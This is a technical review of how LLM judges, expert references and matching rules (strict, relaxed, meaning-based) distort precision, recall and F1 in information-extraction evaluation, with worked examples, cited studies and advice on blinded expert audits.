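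Other studies report correlations between models' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that two models fail on exactly the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found average correlations of 0.33 to 0.39 on its three sets of questions about sentence meaning. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between five models on practical calculations, with the highest between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which come from different companies. For forecasts of real events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The forecasting figures may overstate the correlation in extraction, because one surprising event can make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

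Different models may fail on the same items because those items are hard. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which human annotators disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty of this kind explains only a small part of the original correlation. Using a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with cheaper, faster "decision models" and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible reasons include similar training, overly literal reading and conventions that the instructions did not state, but the data could not separate them.

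Direct evidence from extraction is scarcer. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) found that Qwen, versions of Llama and a Llama model adapted to medicine wrongly inferred drug use from notes that mentioned alcohol or smoking. If one of these models made this error and another judged its output, the judge could accept the false item, raising both precision and recall.

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) has the most detailed measurement. Four open models searched 15,600 annual reports of US companies for numerical limits in debt agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. To find errors that all four shared, other LLMs from Anthropic and OpenAI read a sample of 420 reports in full. They found a limit in 138 of 140 reports that all four models had flagged, but also in 16 of 220 that none had flagged.

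About 5% of the reports that no model flagged did contain a limit, after weighting to represent all the reports. These were about one in eight of all reports with a limit, so no model's recall could be above roughly 88%. If one of the four models had served as the reference for another, none of these omissions would have counted against the model being scored. The estimate depends on LLM readers, which may have missed some of the same limits or reported limits that did not qualify.

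All 16 omissions came from rules that the models shared, such as a keyword search that left the relevant passage out of the text they received, or instructions that did not ask for that type of clause. None happened because the models overlooked a clause they had been asked to find. A judge from another model family would make the same mistakes if it received the same excerpts and instructions. Evaluators who want an independent reference therefore need to vary the input and the task description as well as the model.

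Agreement between models cannot reveal errors that they all share. Gun treats each output as the correct answer plus an error shared by all the models and an error specific to one model. Comparing two outputs cancels the correct answer and the shared error, leaving only the specific errors. In Gun's data, also counting limits found in documents attached to the reports raised the share of reports that each model flagged by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but changed disagreement between any two models by at most 0.3 points.

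Human references may also share errors with a language model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a model trained largely on medical texts written by humans may learn the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians. For instance, both clinicians and models can fixate on a first impression. But they may not do this on the same patients, so the paper recommends measuring the overlap in errors case by case.

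### When can two systems change places?

A reference that gives every system the wrong score can still rank them correctly. If mistakes are independent, every system's apparent precision is g + p·(r − g), where p is its true precision and r and g are the shares of true and false items that the reference includes. As long as r is greater than g, the more precise system scores higher, but the gap between systems shrinks. If r is 0.9 and g is 0.1, a true difference of 5 points becomes 4.

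F1 can rank two systems in the wrong order even when the mistakes are independent, because shorter lists score relatively better against a shorter reference. For example, a second system that extracts 240 items, 178 of them true, has a true F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the first system. If the reference misses half of the true items at random, the second system scores 0.52 and the first 0.53. The true difference is only one point and the reference is very incomplete, so such reversals are probably a problem mainly for close comparisons.

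Errors shared with the reference can reverse much larger differences between systems. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated comparisons of two medical tests against an imperfect reference. The estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity between the tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors closely matched the reference's and the other's did not.

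Suppose a third system is scored against the lenient judge described above. It finds 170 of the 200 true items and adds 30 false ones, for a true F1 of 0.85. It does not share the judge's errors. It finds 17 of the 20 true items that the judge omits, and extracts none of the 20 false items that the judge includes. Only 153 of its items match the judge's list of 200, so its F1 against the judge is 0.765. The first system scores 0.90 against the same list, although its true F1 is 5 points lower than the third system's.

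Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) observed such a reversal in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Judge models marked free-text answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. A large Qwen2.5 judge marked Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was correct on 41% and Llama-3.1-70B on 51%.

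The judges' preference extended beyond their own model families. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled their own, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. Like Kim and colleagues, they also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

A judge can also reverse the order of systems that are all better than it is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for yes-or-no questions where every system is right whenever the judge is. Suppose the judge is right on 84% of questions. A system that is right on 88% agrees with the judge on those 84% and on the 12% where both are wrong, so its apparent accuracy is 96%. A system that is right on 92% shares wrong answers with the judge on 8% of questions, so it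 scores 92%. A perfect system agrees with the judge only where the judge is right, so it scores 84%.

In practice, a system that is better than the judge usually still makes some mistakes that the judge avoids. In 2024, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, whose own accuracy was 79%, to judge the ten best models on a multiple-choice benchmark. The resulting ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed.

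Under the limit given earlier, a judge whose verdicts are correct 95% of the time can put a score up to 5 points too high or too low. Two systems' scores can be wrong in opposite directions, so only a true difference of more than 10 points guarantees the correct ranking. Dorner and colleagues calculate that to guarantee it for systems that differ by 2 points, the judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time for each system. These figures describe the worst case. A judge that is equally lenient towards both systems can rank them correctly even if it is right much less often.

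Recent judge models vary widely in how well they rank systems. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. The answers came from nine systems, which form 36 system pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ranked 34 of the 36 system pairs in the same order as the votes. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each matched the votes on 30, and GPT-6 Luna matched on only 21, close to the 18 expected from guessing.

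These judges compared answers by preference, and a user's vote is not a correct answer in the way a drug dose is. Han and Kim found that three low-cost judges all disagreed with the vote on 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Shared bias may explain some of this gap, but good judges will also all disagree with the vote when the user picks the worse answer.

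The ranking also depends on which comparisons a judge gets wrong. In a simulation, *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) gave several judges the same 60% agreement with human choices but varied which comparisons they got wrong. Judges that erred mostly on systems of similar quality ranked the systems much better than judges that erred on systems far apart in quality.

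## How do strict and relaxed matching change the gap?

A system can score differently against two references that list the same diagnoses in different words. The matching rule determines how much a difference in wording lowers the score, so it can widen or narrow the gap between judge-based and expert-based scores.

### Four matching rules

Take another invented note:

> 31-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with asthma, severe iron deficiency anaemia, gestational diabetes and high blood pressure.

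The expert reference lists the four diagnoses in the note's exact wording. A system returns asthma, iron deficiency anaemia, diabetes and hypertension. The table shows the scores for this output under four common matching rules.

| System's item | Reference item | Identical text | Overlap, full credit | Shared words, partial credit | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| asthma | asthma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
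| iron deficiency anaemia | severe iron deficiency anaemia | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 0 or 1 |
| diabetes | gestational diabetes | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| hypertension | high blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **F1** | | **0.25** | **0.75** | **0.63** | **0.50 or 0.75** |

The first three rules, applied earlier to "chronic kidney disease", require identical text, give full credit for any overlap between items of the same type, and give partial credit for shared words. Under the last rule, a person or a model decides whether two items mean the same thing, and the score depends on how much detail they require. F1 is 0.50 if they require "severe" and 0.75 if they don't.

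The last three rules cannot simply be ranked from strict to lenient. Overlap accepts "diabetes" and rejects the synonym "hypertension". A rule based on meaning accepts "hypertension" but rejects "diabetes", because gestational diabetes is a distinct condition that usually ends with the pregnancy. Both rules can still give an F1 of 0.75.

Some tasks need to match terms by meaning. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which name the same thing but share no words. In one part of *En-ViMedNER* (2026), a medical dataset in English and Vietnamese, an extracted term may be a correct translation that differs from the wording in the reference. A judge model therefore matches the terms, and the label must also be correct.

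Relaxed matching has many variants. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing private information from text, describes several, including one that accepts any fragment of an item and one that scores the share of characters two passages have in common. In *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), a project at the German central bank, a value counts as correct if it is more than 80% similar to any of the relevant annotations.

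Papers use "strict" and "relaxed" for different matching rules. In *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), relaxed matching ignores an item's type but still requires identical boundaries, so the output above would score 0.25 under both the strict and relaxed rules. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026), an LLM decides even the strict matches, and it accepts pairs such as "USA" and "United States". That strict rule would probably accept "hypertension" and give an F1 of 0.50.

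### Pairing outputs with reference items

Under relaxed matching, one output can match several reference items. For example, if the system returned all the diagnoses as one long item, that item would overlap with all four reference items, and a scorer that checked each list separately would report perfect precision and recall.

One-to-one assignment prevents this by letting each output match at most one reference item, and vice versa. The long item then counts as one match, so precision is 1/1, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 0.40. If the system instead split the anaemia into "iron deficiency" and "anaemia", one would match and the other would be a false positive.

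The scorer also has to choose which extracted fact to pair with which reference fact. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) first scores every possible pair by how similar the spelling is, and finds the set of pairs with the highest total score. An LLM then checks whether the two facts in each pair mean the same thing. If the note above also listed hyperthyroidism and the system missed it, the first step might pair "hypertension" with "hyperthyroidism" because the words are spelled alike. The LLM would reject the pair, and the correct extraction of hypertension would count as an error.

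### How much the rule alone changes a score

The cleanest test keeps the output and the reference fixed and changes only the matching rule. Dwivedi and Soni (2026) did this in *Beyond Exact Match*, using 6,400 predictions of products' brand, colour, size or material by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their exact rule ignored only differences in capitalisation and surrounding spaces. Their fuzzy rule compared the shorter text with the most similar stretch of the longer one and required 80% similarity. Switching to fuzzy matching raised F1 from 0.496 to 0.617 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.513 to 0.622 for Gemini.

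The two models differed by only 0.005 under fuzzy matching, and Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the matching rule matters far more than the choice of model. Both were low-cost models, so this may not hold for models further apart in ability. The matching rule also changed how much a better prompt appeared to help. Adding three labelled examples raised Gemini's F1 by 0.063 under exact matching but by only 0.021 under fuzzy matching. Much of the improvement under exact matching probably came from copying the format of the labels.

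Models trained on a dataset's own labels have a similar advantage. *Automated Extraction of Key Entities from Non-English Mammography Reports* (Akcali, Cubuk and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison on clinical text. GPT-4, given five examples, had an F1 of 0.593 under exact matching and 0.861 under relaxed matching. BioClinicalBERT, a smaller model adapted to clinical text, scored 0.785 and 0.901, so its lead shrank from 19 points to 4. This is likely because BioClinicalBERT learned in training where the annotators placed item boundaries, while GPT-4 had to infer them from five examples.

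Tan and colleagues found the largest effect. Five models, including GPT-5.4, extracted information from 52 scientific papers, and a judge model compared their output with one expert's annotations. The strict score counts only exact matches in meaning. The medium score also accepts items with more detail than the reference, and the lenient score accepts items with less detail as well. The study descriptors were population, country and sample size, and the method fields included variables and statistical methods. "Linked" means the models had to combine several fields correctly, such as a population and its sample size.

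| Average F1, % | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single study descriptors | 53.4 | 65.5 | 78.2 |
| Linked study descriptors | 20.7 | 42.7 | 71.3 |
| Single method fields | 56.1 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| Linked method fields | 35.8 | 42.5 | 47.2 |
| Final answers about descriptors | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Final answers about methods | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The matching rule affects conclusions about the models. Linking study descriptors appears to lower scores by 33 points under strict matching, 23 under medium and only 7 under lenient. For method fields, the drop is about 20 points under all three, so detail and wording are not the main difficulty there.

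Tan and colleagues attribute the drop from single to linked fields to the difficulty of combining fields. For study descriptors, the population field could explain much of the drop. Populations are hard to match because a paper can describe them at many levels of detail, such as "children" or "children aged 5–18 years". The published medium scores average about 41% for populations alone, compared with 83% for countries and 75% for sample sizes. Every linked descriptor includes the population, and the linked descriptors average 42.7%, about the same as populations alone.

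The final answers scored the same under strict and lenient matching because they had to equal the correct value or set exactly. They were mostly counts and averages, such as the number of countries in a set of papers, and a single missing or duplicated item can make a count wrong. The lists behind the answers about descriptors reached an F1 of 80.3% under lenient matching, but only 39.0% of those answers were right.

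Relaxed matching does not always raise scores much. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (Schroeder, Jaldi and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of three LLMs with human coding of 112 studies. Accepting answers that were accurate but not identical to the human coding raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.05, and most of the answers that failed strict matching were still wrong under relaxed matching.

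### References that reuse the system's wording

An item that a verifier or corrector accepts enters the reference in the system's own words, so it matches even under strict rules. An independent expert or annotator model may word the same item differently, so strict matching can create a gap between judge-based and expert-based scores even when the judge and the expert agree about every item.

Suppose a system extracts 100 items and 80 are correct. An expert independently lists 100 items, including those 80, but words 30 of the 80 differently. A corrector accepts the same 80 and replaces the other 20 with items that share no words with the originals.

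| Reference | Strict F1 | Same-meaning F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's own list | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Corrected output | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gap | 0.30 | 0 |

The 30-point gap under strict matching comes entirely from differences in wording. An evaluator who saw only the strict scores might conclude that the corrector was too lenient.

Published comparisons can mix this effect with others. For Turkish mammography reports, Akcali and colleagues report an F1 of 0.84 under exact matching and 0.99 under relaxed matching. However, the two figures do not describe the same output:

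- For the relaxed score, Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled 85 reports, and clinicians and radiologists corrected its labels in a spreadsheet. The corrected labels were the reference.
- For the exact score, the researchers trained a smaller model on Gemini's labels and compared its output with human annotations of 75 other reports.

The difference of 15 points does not measure the effect of relaxed matching, because the model, the reports and the reference changed along with the matching rule. The reference for the relaxed score also depended on how Gemini had divided the text. The specialists corrected the label of each passage Gemini had marked, so they had little opportunity to record a wrong boundary. A standard scoring program that normally checks boundaries gave the same score of 0.99 on this data.

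When a model labels text independently, its boundaries can differ from those in the original labels. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compared LLM-written labels with the original ones in several datasets. On OntoNotes, a large collection of text with labelled names, the best LLM-written labels had a strict F1 of 0.708. Of the errors, 30.2% had the right type but partly wrong boundaries, and 9.3% had the right boundaries but the wrong type.

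Strict scoring counts an item with a wrong boundary or type twice, as a false positive and a false negative. The published error shares imply that F1 would rise to about 0.83 if boundary errors counted as matches, but only to about 0.75 if type errors did instead, as they do under the relaxed rule in *Same Output, Different Gold*. On BC5CDR, a dataset of chemicals and diseases, most errors were missing items, which would still count as errors under either rule.

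Training on a dataset's labels does not eliminate boundary errors either. In *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), partial overlaps with the reference made up 65.2% of a fine-tuned model's errors on CMeEE-V2, a Chinese medical dataset. About half of the boundary errors were within two tokens of the correct position. If one such model served as the reference for another, strict matching would count many small differences between them as errors.

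### Judge and expert in the substance use study

In Mahbub and colleagues' study of veterans' notes, switching from strict to relaxed matching widened the F1 gap between judge and expert from 0.025 to 0.037. On the 100 notes that both reviewed, relaxed matching raised F1 by about 0.019 against the judge but only 0.0075 against the expert.

This is the opposite of the invented example, where the expert wrote an independent list and relaxed matching closed the gap. In the substance use study, the judge and the psychologist both started from Llama's output, so any item that either of them accepted probably kept Llama's wording. Only items that they changed, rejected or added could make a difference.

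The kinds of those changes may explain why relaxed matching raised scores more against the judge. A correction that keeps part of the original text, such as one that removes an unsupported severity, scores zero under strict matching but gets partial credit under relaxed matching. If the psychologist more often rejected a diagnosis entirely, or added one that Llama had missed, no words would overlap and both rules would give zero.

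Across all 80,006 notes the judge reviewed, relaxed recall was slightly higher than relaxed precision. This suggests that the judge's corrections were on average a little shorter than Llama's text, which gives some support to the first part of this explanation.

The sample of 100 notes is too small to test the explanation. If the scores are averages over the roughly 146 extractions estimated earlier, relaxing the rule added credit equal to about 2.8 full matches when the judge was the reference and 1.1 when the expert was. At half credit each, that is about six near misses for the judge and two for the expert. If these are eight different extractions, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time. If the expert's two near misses were also among the judge's six, the remaining split would be four to none, which would be expected by chance 12.5% of the time for a split that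 uneven in either direction.

The paper gives the judge's strict F1 as 0.8 but the other scores to four decimals, so the gain from relaxed matching is slightly uncertain. If the unrounded strict F1 was between 0.795 and 0.805, relaxed matching added between 0.014 and 0.024.

The 923 expert-annotated notes used to choose the prompt give a more informative comparison because there are far more of them. The last column of the table shows what share of the difference between the strict score and a perfect score was eliminated by the relaxed rule.

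| Reference | Notes | Strict F1 | Relaxed F1 | Gain | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert annotations | 923 | 0.858 | 0.900 | 0.042 | 30% |
| Judge's corrections | 80,006 | 0.774 | 0.796 | 0.023 | 10% |
| Judge's corrections | 100 | 0.80 | 0.819 | 0.019 | 10% |
| Expert review of the output | 100 | 0.775 | 0.783 | 0.0075 | 3% |

The first row uses the prompt that the researchers chose for the main study. The other prompts gained slightly more, between 0.044 and 0.048. Relaxing the rule therefore had about twice as much effect against the expert annotations as against the judge's corrections. The gain against the expert reference in the last row is closer to the gain against the judge's reference than to the gain against the other expert reference. This would be expected if the gain depended mainly on whether the reference started from Llama's output, regardless of whether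 a person or a model made it.

The comparison is uncontrolled, and the notes selected for conflicts with the diagnosis codes may contain more outright errors than the 923 do. An expert could separate the two explanations by annotating some of the difficult notes without seeing Llama's output.

### How accurate are models as matchers?

The reliability of a matching rule based on meaning depends on the person or model applying it. To check their judge, Tan and colleagues had two annotators classify 100 pairs of extracted and reference items as exact, more detailed, less detailed or different. The annotators agreed on 93 pairs, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 85% of those, or about 79.

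How the roughly 14 errors affect the scores depends on their type. If the judge called a more detailed item "exact", only the strict score would rise. If it called a different item "less detailed", only the lenient score would rise. The sample contained equal numbers of each verdict, so the 85% does not measure the judge's accuracy on the actual mix of pairs.

Longer text is harder to match. *LexRel* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal relations in Chinese civil cases, used DeepSeek-V3 to compare extracted items with the reference, and an expert checked 193 of its decisions. DeepSeek was right on 95.4% of the subjects of a relation and 96.9% of the objects, which are usually short, but on 81.0% of the descriptions of the parties' rights and obligations, which can be a paragraph long. Two descriptions can share some obligations and differ on others, so a yes-or-no verdict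 fits them less well.

Older models did much worse on a harder version of the task, in which judges counted the relations in a system's full response. Their accuracy was usually below 50% in *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction*, a study from early 2025.

The judges performed better when the extraction system returned its relations in a structured format (JSON) instead of free text. The paper reports an average improvement of about 15%. The published results show a gain of about 23 percentage points on BC5CDR and about 4 on each of the other two datasets, so unclear formatting was a major problem on BC5CDR but not the main one on the others.

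These accuracy figures are not comparable with the 85% in the study by Tan and colleagues, because in the 2025 study a judge had to get both the number of correct relations and the total number right for a whole response. If a judge is right on 85% of individual pairs and its errors are independent, it gets every pair right in only 44% of responses with five pairs (0.85⁵). Some errors would cancel out in a count, but the judge also has to count the total correctly. A judge could therefore be right about most individual relations and still have an accuracy below 50% per response.

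Matchers can also be too lenient or too strict. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) describes its matcher, Llama 3.3 70B, as lenient and prone to accepting wrong answers. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* tested a small Qwen3 model and a much larger one as matchers. Their accuracy differed by 1.4% on average, but where they disagreed, the small model was usually stricter and tended to reject correct answers that were reworded in less obvious ways. Replacing the matcher can change a relaxed score even if the written rule stays the same.

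Specific instructions leave less room for interpretation. In the German central bank project, the matcher had separate instructions for each field, such as treating different subtypes of the same financial instrument as equivalent and ignoring formatting, language and scanning errors. The matcher's output also included reasons for its scores, which helped the researchers improve the instructions.

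### What a large difference means

A much higher relaxed score means that many outputs resemble a reference item without matching it exactly, but some of these outputs may still be wrong. Dwivedi and Soni's fuzzy rule accepted 737 (23.2%) of the 3,172 predictions that the exact rule had rejected. They treat all 737 as correct and report that all 50 examples they inspected were correct.

Their published examples are less clear-cut. "100% cotton" for "Cotton" is harmless, but "Purple and silver" for "Purple" and "Mesh and synthetic" for "Mesh" add a colour and a material. The reference may have left these out, or the model may have added them wrongly. The fuzzy rule gives full marks to any text that contains the reference value, so it treats both cases the same. An evaluator has to compare a random sample of the newly accepted items with the source text to find out which occurred.

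Separating extra detail from missing detail, as Tan and colleagues do, also helps. For linked study descriptors, accepting extra detail raised F1 by 22 points, and accepting missing detail raised it by another 29. Extra detail may be correct information that the annotator chose to leave out. Missing detail can make an item useless for some purposes. For example, "children" may be enough for a search index but not for a review that includes only studies of children under five.

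A small difference between strict and relaxed scores may also mean either that the system words items as the reference does, or that its errors are complete misses, which are errors under either rule. If the reference started from the system's output, a small difference is expected and is only weak evidence of how well the system would match an expert's own wording.

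## How can one tell whether a judge-based score is too high or too low?

The most direct test is to have experts label an audit sample, which is a random subset of the texts, and to score the system on it twice. If its F1 is 0.85 with the judge model as the reference and 0.80 with the experts on the same texts, the judge-based score is probably too high. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw texts at random from the whole collection, including texts from which the system extracted nothing.
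2. Have experts list the correct items from a written rubric, without seeing the output of the system or the judge.
3. Score the system against both references with the same matching rule.
4. Subtract the expert-based score from the judge-based score, separately for precision, recall and F1, and for each category of item.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for each difference.

### Drawing the sample

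Suppose a system extracts diagnoses from 1,000 of 10,000 notes and returns nothing for the other 9,000. Experts label 100 notes from each group. In the notes with extractions they find 100 diagnoses, of which the system had 90. In the empty notes they find two that it missed. Three calculations give three recall figures:

| Calculation | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only notes with extractions | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
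| Both groups added together | 90 | 12 | 0.88 |
| Both groups weighted by size | 900 | 280 | 0.76 |

Only the last figure describes the whole collection. Each sampled note with extractions stands for 10 notes, but each sampled empty note stands for 90, so the two missed diagnoses represent about 180. Medical researchers call the error in the first row partial verification bias. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) explain in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* that sensitivity is too high when patients who test positive are more likely to get the reference test and the analysis drops everyone who didn't get it.

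The weighted figure is still uncertain. Two misses in 100 empty notes are compatible with a true miss rate from 0.2% to 7%, which would put recall between 0.88 and 0.55 even if all the other counts were exact. So when most texts are empty, the audit needs to sample many empty texts.

Evaluators can also divide the texts by category, length or the system's own confidence, as long as they sample at random within each group and weight the results by group size. The confidence scores don't have to be accurate. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group received the same number of labels and 2.46 when larger groups received more. Equal allocation put too many labels in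 groups that contained few answers. An evaluator who wants a separate figure for a rare category still has to oversample it.

An output that failed a technical check is different from an empty one. *From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, 2026) describes a pipeline in which four models extracted economic shocks and other risks from US companies' annual reports. The pipeline rejected a model's whole response if any part failed verification, which left 77.6% of the risk sections with usable results from all four models. Checking each part separately raised this to 98.6% for current and past shocks. The rejected sections were mostly long or old, so an audit of the accepted ones would have overrepresented short, recent texts. Treating the rejected responses as empty would have made missing data look like omissions by the models. An audit should therefore include failed outputs in its sample and report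 them separately.

### Labelling without seeing the output

Experts should not see the extracted items before labelling, because suggestions can pull their labels towards the system's output, as happened with the crowd workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. Stahlmann and colleagues likewise write that an expert panel serving as the reference must not know the result of the test under study.

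Listing every item in a text takes experts longer than checking a few extractions. If experts only have time to check extractions, they should at least receive accepted and rejected ones mixed together, without the judge's verdicts. In *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI-written clinical notes, a physician reviewed 21 documentation failures that an automated panel had confirmed and nine serious ones that it had rejected. The physician tended to agree that both kinds were real failures, which suggests that the panel was too strict. Reviewing only the confirmed failures would have made the panel look accurate. Checking a mix of accepted and rejected extractions can measure the error in precision but not in recall.

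*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes stricter blinding in a study of clinical answers. Three physicians saw only the case and the response, not the model's name, the experimental condition or the verdicts of two judge models. The researchers also assembled an extra set with more of the rare positive cases, without looking at the judges' labels.

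The rubric must define the task the same way as the instructions to the system and the judge. In Gun's study, Claude Opus 5.5 audited the extracted records with a rubric that was narrower than the extraction prompt in several places, for instance in excluding effects that a company described only as possible. About 36% of the records were correct by this rubric and an estimated 45% by the original prompt. If experts had used the narrow rubric and the judge the original prompt, the judge would have looked about 9 points too lenient because the definitions differed.

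A good rubric also makes experts more consistent, as the immunotherapy study by Xie and colleagues showed. Fox and colleagues wrote one for grading the severity of documentation errors. When two clinicians used it to grade different findings, 25 of their 32 grades matched the originals and the rest differed by one grade. A second expert should label at least part of the sample, so that evaluators can see whether the difference between judge and expert changes sign with the choice of expert.

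### Signed differences and the two kinds of disagreement

In an invented audit, the system extracts 100 items. The judge accepts 82 of them and lists 10 others that the system missed. The experts' own list contains 80 of the extracted items and 20 that the system missed.

| Measure | Judge | Experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.80 | +0.02 |
| Recall | 0.89 | 0.80 | +0.09 |
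| F1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.05 |

Most of the error is in recall, because the judge found only half as many omissions as the experts did. Reporting only F1 would obscure this. If experts write their own list, the scoring rule should accept different wording for the same item, since strict matching can create a gap of its own.

Precision scored by the judge minus precision scored by the experts equals (b − c)/n, where b is the number of extracted items that only the judge accepts, c is the number that only the experts accept, and n is the total number of extracted items. Here b is 7 and c is 5, so the difference is 2 points, although the judge and the experts disagree on 12 items. If b were 27 and c were 25, the difference would still be 2 points, but they would disagree on 52 items, and the judge would be of little use for deciding which items to keep.

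Opposite errors may also fall in different categories. Suppose half of the 100 items are diagnoses and half are drugs:

| Items | n | b | c | Difference in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 50 | 6 | 0 | +0.12 |
| Drugs | 50 | 1 | 5 | −0.08 |
| All | 100 | 7 | 5 | +0.02 |

The overall score is nearly right, but using the judge to compare the two categories gives a difference that is off by 20 points. If the system later extracted mostly drugs, the overall score would go from too high to too low.

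The same can happen when the system improves, because a judge's two kinds of error cancel out at only one level of true precision. For a judge that accepts 30% of wrong items and rejects 10% of correct ones, that level is 0.75. An audit should therefore also report b as a share of the items the expert rejected and c as a share of those the expert accepted.

These two rates are needed even when most of the judge's verdicts are correct. In the study by Choi and colleagues, 84% of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers were correct. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 81% of the time without detecting any errors.

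### Why agreement does not show direction

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical judge models, compares them on three widely reported measures: agreement rate, Cohen's kappa and correlation. None of the three shows whether a judge is too lenient or too strict.

Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, a common alternative, correct the observed agreement A for the agreement C expected by chance:

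coefficient = (A − C) / (1 − C).

They differ in how they calculate C. Write j for the share of items the judge accepts, e for the share the expert accepts, and m for the average of the two. Then

- for kappa, C = j·e + (1 − j)·(1 − e)
- for AC1, C = 2·m·(1 − m).

If both raters accept about half of the items, C is close to 0.5 in either formula. If both accept nearly everything, C approaches 1 for kappa and 0 for AC1. Kappa can then be very low even though the raters almost always agree. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) calls this a paradox. The next table shows it with invented counts.

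| Case | Both accept | b | c | Both reject | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Difference in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the items correct | 45 | 7 | 5 | 43 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 | +0.02 |
| Most items correct | 75 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 88% | 0.61 | 0.83 | +0.02 |
| Nearly all items correct | 86 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 88% | 0.19 | 0.86 | +0.02 |
| Lenient judge | 75 | 12 | 0 | 13 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.83 | +0.12 |
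| Strict judge | 75 | 0 | 12 | 13 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| Most items correct, plus 900 empty fields | 975 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 98.8% | 0.68 | 0.99 | +0.02 |

In the first three rows, only the balance of correct and wrong items changes, yet kappa falls from 0.76 to 0.19 while AC1 rises. The lenient and strict judges have the same kappa and AC1, although the lenient judge overstates precision by 12 points and the strict judge understates it by 12. Both formulas treat the judge and the expert alike, so swapping b and c changes neither coefficient.

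Real audits show the same pattern. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), two reviews of 50 clinical cases checked whether a model's selection left out critical evidence. They agreed on 96% of the cases, but kappa was 0.000. Because omissions were flagged so rarely, a kappa of exactly zero means that one review flagged two cases and the other flagged none. AC1 would be 0.96. Both disagreements went the same way, but neither kappa nor AC1 measures direction.

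In the immunotherapy study, kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.16, and the published counts give an AC1 of 0.45. Neither value would change if the judge had wrongly accepted 18 triples instead of wrongly rejecting 18.

The last row of the table adds 900 empty fields that both the judge and the expert consider correctly empty. Agreement rises to 98.8% and AC1 to 0.99, but the errors on the 100 extracted items stay the same. For the veterans' notes, AC1 was 0.91 across all 11 substance categories, including the empty ones, but 0.80 for the extractions without a matching diagnosis code.

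The effect of empty cases is even clearer in Mahbub and colleagues' comparison of Llama's output with the diagnosis codes. Agreement was highest for inhalants (99.91%) and lowest for alcohol (75.28%). But on the extractions that the judge reviewed, Llama's relaxed F1 was lowest for inhalants (0.59) and highest for alcohol (0.87). Only 0.07% of the patients had an inhalant code, so Llama could match the codes for almost every patient by extracting nothing.

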